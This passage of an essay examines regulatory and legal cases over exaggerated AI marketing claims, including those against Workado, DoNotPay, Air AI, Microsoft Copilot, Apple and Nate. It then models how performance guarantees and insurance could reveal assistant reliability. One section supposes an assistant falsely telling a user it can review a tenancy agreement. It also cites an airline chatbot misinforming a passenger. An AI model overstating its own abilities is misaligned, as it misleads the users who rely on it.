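When the FTC announced the case, it said the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text, and one of its directors said the tool did no better than a coin toss. That overstates the failure, because 53.2 percent is the detection rate for AI-written texts alone. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human ones. A text it flagged would then be AI-written 93 percent of the time, but a text it did not flag would be human-written only 67 percent of the time. Customers who had only the 98 percent figure could not have calculated these rates.

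The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes terms that let Workado make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. The order lasts 20 years. The announced terms include no payment, but each later violation can cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, but it had to send its customers a letter drafted by the FTC. In the draft, which CyberScoop quotes, Workado promises to make no more accuracy claims "unless we can prove them."

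The duty to describe the evidence may help customers more than the threat of a fine. If Workado had described its evidence in 2023, readers could have seen that the 98 percent figure came from tests on research abstracts.

### Claims that nobody had tested

The complaint accused Workado of making a claim that was false, misleading or unsupported at the time, so the FTC did not have to show that Workado knew this. A provider can't defend an untested claim by saying that it believed it, so it has a reason to test the claim before making it.

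DoNotPay called its online subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and it hired no lawyers to check the quality of the results. In January 2025, the FTC approved a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also barred the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

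An outside test does not prove a company's claims if the company influenced the test. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a review of AI marketing cases by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the FTC's action against Evolv Technologies, whose AI scanners look for weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design a third party's test report and removed unfavorable information from it without disclosing either fact. Under the 2024 settlement, Evolv had to let clients cancel their contracts.

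The National Advertising Division (2025), or NAD, the US advertising industry's body for reviewing advertisements, applied a similar standard to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs. NAD opened the inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. Microsoft had advertised that 67 percent of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70 percent after 10 weeks and 75 percent after more than 10 weeks. These figures accurately reported a survey of 885 users. But NAD considered the claim an objective one, even though it used the word "say", and found that users' impressions of their own productivity did not support it. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

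During the inquiry, Microsoft withdrew five other claims, including one that users wrote first drafts 43 percent faster, so NAD did not judge them. Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025).

NAD was more lenient about what Microsoft had left out. Copilot could summarize at most 80,000 words and rewrite at most 3,000, but Microsoft disclosed these limits only on separate support pages. NAD accepted this because Microsoft's data showed that very few users reached the limits. That is reasonable for most customers, though someone with unusually long contracts would still have got the wrong impression.

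Evidence rules may also push companies towards vaguer claims. Workado advertised its tool as "one of the most trusted" and as 98 percent accurate, and the FTC's only charge concerned the accuracy figure. But vague wording isn't always safe. NAD objected to Microsoft's description of Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data" because users had to copy text by hand from the chat program into Word or PowerPoint.

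### What false claims have cost

| Who made the claim | What they claimed | What the other side alleged or found | Who brought the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector was 98% accurate | It had no evidence for everyday text | FTC | No payment, but a notice to customers and limits on future claims |
| DoNotPay | Its service could replace a human lawyer | It had never tested this | FTC | $193,000 |
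| Cox Media Group and two partners | Their AI targeted advertisements using conversations near smart devices | They resold email lists | FTC | $930,000 |
| Air AI | Its AI could replace customer-service staff, and buyers would earn back their money | The software was faulty, and buyers lost money | FTC | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable |
| Microsoft | Users said Copilot made them more productive | The survey measured only perceptions | NAD | Changes to the advertising |
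| Apple | Its new AI features were ready | Some of them were not | Buyers of its phones | $250 million settlement |
| The founder of Nate | Its app used AI to complete purchases | Contractors placed the orders | Securities regulator and federal prosecutors | Undecided in June 2026 |

Three of these cases settled in 2026. The FTC settled with Air AI in March, and in May it announced its settlement with Cox Media Group and the partners, whose payments go to customers. The FTC (2026) announced in August that the Cox orders are final.

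In the Apple case, buyers sued because the company had advertised AI features, including an upgrade to its assistant Siri, before they were available. According to Loeb & Loeb, the buyers' survey put the value of the Siri advertising at 5.5 percent of the price of a phone, or about $61 on an average of $1,110. Across 37 million phones, that comes to $2.26 billion, nine times what Apple agreed to pay. The settlement works out at less than $7 a phone, although Gioino (2026) reported in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver* that a buyer could get up to $95. Apple admitted no wrongdoing and argued that people buy iPhones for many other reasons, and no court tested the survey. But if the estimate was anywhere near right, Apple made far more from the advertising than the settlement cost it.

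The case also shows how a ruling without a fine can still cost a company money. NAD had criticized Apple's "Available Now" banner in April 2025, and the buyers' lawyers quoted its findings in their amended complaint.

A penalty deters a company that weighs gains against risks only if it exceeds the gain from the false claim divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted the Air AI case as the FTC's twelfth on exaggerated AI claims since 2024, which suggests that the chance of being caught is small. Techdirt called DoNotPay's $193,000 payment "small potatoes" for a company that had raised over $25 million. However, funding is a poor measure of what the claim earned, and the notice to subscribers may have hurt DoNotPay's business more than the payment did.

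People who mislead investors can face heavier penalties. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. He had raised more than $42 million, and the SEC alleges that he falsely told investors the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement. He claimed success rates of 93 to 97 percent, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The government alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines, and later Romania, placed the orders by hand. They allegedly handled investors' orders first, so an investor who tried the app would have seen it work unusually well.

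The SEC wants the founder to give up his gains, pay a penalty and accept a ban on running public companies. He also faces criminal charges, to which he has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describe this as the first case on AI claims to head for trial instead of settling. In an earlier case, the SEC accused the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, of inventing results for an AI fraud detector. He pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and received a year and a day in prison. A prison term is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine, but securities law protects investors, and people who only use a company's product benefit indirectly at best.

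### When the assistant makes the claim itself

People wrote or spoke every claim in the table. An assistant can also make a false claim that no employee wrote, such as wrongly telling a user that it can review a tenancy agreement.

The rules seem broad enough to cover such an answer. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Workado complaint refers to claims made "directly or indirectly, expressly or by implication". NAD's definition of advertising includes paid commercial messages in any medium that are meant to persuade people that a product is useful. In the Copilot case, NAD treated support pages as advertising because Microsoft sold licenses on the same website. An assistant's recommendation of its own paid version would probably fit this definition more easily than an overestimate of its abilities made while working for an existing customer.

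None of these cases tested the point, however. The buyers' lawyers in the Apple case told the court that there were few trial rulings and virtually no appeal rulings on AI products of any kind. The closest decision is probably *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it dealt with a mistake about the airline's fares rather than a false claim about the chatbot's abilities.

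A provider can't gather evidence for every sentence its assistant might produce, but it can compare what the assistant says about itself with how the assistant performs on a sample of tasks. A regulator could ask whether the provider had done this.

### A guarantee that only a good assistant can afford

To punish a false claim, someone has to prove that the provider's statement was false or unsupported, but under a guarantee the customer has to show only that the assistant failed at her task. Grossman's 1981 paper, which set out the disclosure argument, also explains that a warranty can inform buyers because it costs the seller more to offer if the product fails more often.

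Suppose a provider charges a fee of 1 per task, spends 0.3 on running the assistant and pays the customer 2 whenever it fails. If the assistant succeeds with probability p, the provider earns on average

1 − 0.3 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.3.

A provider earns 0.5 per task if its assistant is right 90 percent of the time and loses 0.1 if it is right 60 percent of the time. It breaks even at 65 percent. A customer who sees this guarantee can infer that the assistant succeeds at least 65 percent of the time, as long as the provider knows the assistant's success rate and expects to pay the penalty when it fails.

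The guarantee also protects a customer who infers nothing from it, because she no longer needs to know how reliable the assistant is. If a correct review is worth 2 to her and a failed one is worth nothing, she gains 1 after the fee whether the assistant succeeds or she collects the payout.

| Payout for a failure | Average earnings at 90% success | Average earnings at 60% success | Success rate needed to break even |
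|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 86% |

A payout of 1 is the same as a refund, or as charging only for completed tasks. This pricing is fairer to the customer, but it doesn't keep out the weaker assistant, which still earns 0.3 per task. Cheaper computing makes the problem worse. If running costs fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the weaker assistant would earn 0.15 per task even with a payout of 2.

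Customers can learn more from a provider's choice between pricing plans than from either plan alone. Suppose customers would pay either a flat 0.75 per task or 1 per completed task. The better provider would average 0.9 per task by charging for results, so it prefers that plan. The weaker one would average 0.6, so it prefers the flat fee. Once customers noticed this, they would pay less for flat-fee assistants, just as they lower their estimate of a provider that withholds its test score.

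### Who decides whether the task succeeded

These calculations assume that the provider pays for every failure. The provider whose assistant succeeds 60 percent of the time breaks even if it refuses one valid claim in eight, and makes a profit if it refuses more. The same happens if customers overlook one failure in eight. Tenants may never notice that an assistant missed a clause, so a guarantee on contract reviews could attract the providers it should exclude. A guarantee works better for tasks with an obvious result, such as whether a program runs.

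Letting the customer decide whether the task succeeded creates the opposite problem. If a correct review is worth only 1.5 to her, she gains 0.5 when the assistant succeeds and 1 when it fails, so she has a reason to report a failure or cause one. She may also cause one by accident, perhaps by leaving out pages of the agreement. If customers spoil about 28 percent of tasks, the better assistant's success rate drops from 90 to 65 percent, and its provider no longer makes money from the guarantee.

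Providers can exclude failures that customers cause, but the two sides may disagree about the cause. A complaint quoted by DLA Piper alleges that customers of Air AI had to write out answers to every question a caller might ask. If such a system gives a bad answer, the provider can blame the customer's script, and the customer can reply that she paid for software that didn't need one. An independent judge could settle these disputes, but for small tasks might cost more than the payout.

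### Guarantees from companies that can't pay

Air AI's refund guarantee was one of the false promises alleged in the FTC's case. The company sold software and business coaching for $15,000 to $30,000, and licenses to resell the software for up to $100,000. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI promised a full refund to buyers who were unhappy for any reason or did not earn a set amount, typically two or three times what they had paid, within a few months. Some buyers borrowed money because the guarantee made the purchase look almost risk-free. The FTC alleges that Air AI took in about $19 million and rarely gave refunds.

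A guarantee costs a company no more than any other false claim if the company doesn't intend to pay, and it may be more persuasive. The court order includes a judgment of $18 million, but by the time of the settlement the operators could not pay it, so the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000, or about 0.3 percent.

Even a provider that means to pay may run out of money. If the 60 percent assistant handles 1,000 tasks at a fee of 1, its provider takes in 1,000, spends 300 and owes 800 for failures, which is 100 more than it has left. If the owners have withdrawn the 700, most customers get nothing. Courts can sometimes recover money from the owners. When the FTC settled with Growth Cave, which had overstated how much of an online course business its software could automate, one of the company's chief executives had to sell personal assets to help pay the judgment. A deposit held by a third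 party would be more dependable, but a small provider with a good assistant may not have enough money for one.

An insurer could cover the guarantee instead. Expected payouts are 0.2 per task for the 90 percent assistant and 0.8 for the 60 percent one. If the insurer charges each provider its own expected payout, the weaker provider still loses 0.1 per task and doesn't offer the guarantee. If the insurer can't tell the two apart and charges both the average of 0.5, each provider earns 0.2 per task and both offer it. Customers still receive the payout when an assistant fails, but they can't tell which assistant fails less. To keep the guarantee informative, the insurer has to measure each assistant's failure rate. It has a strong reason to measure carefully, because it loses money on every assistant it overrates.
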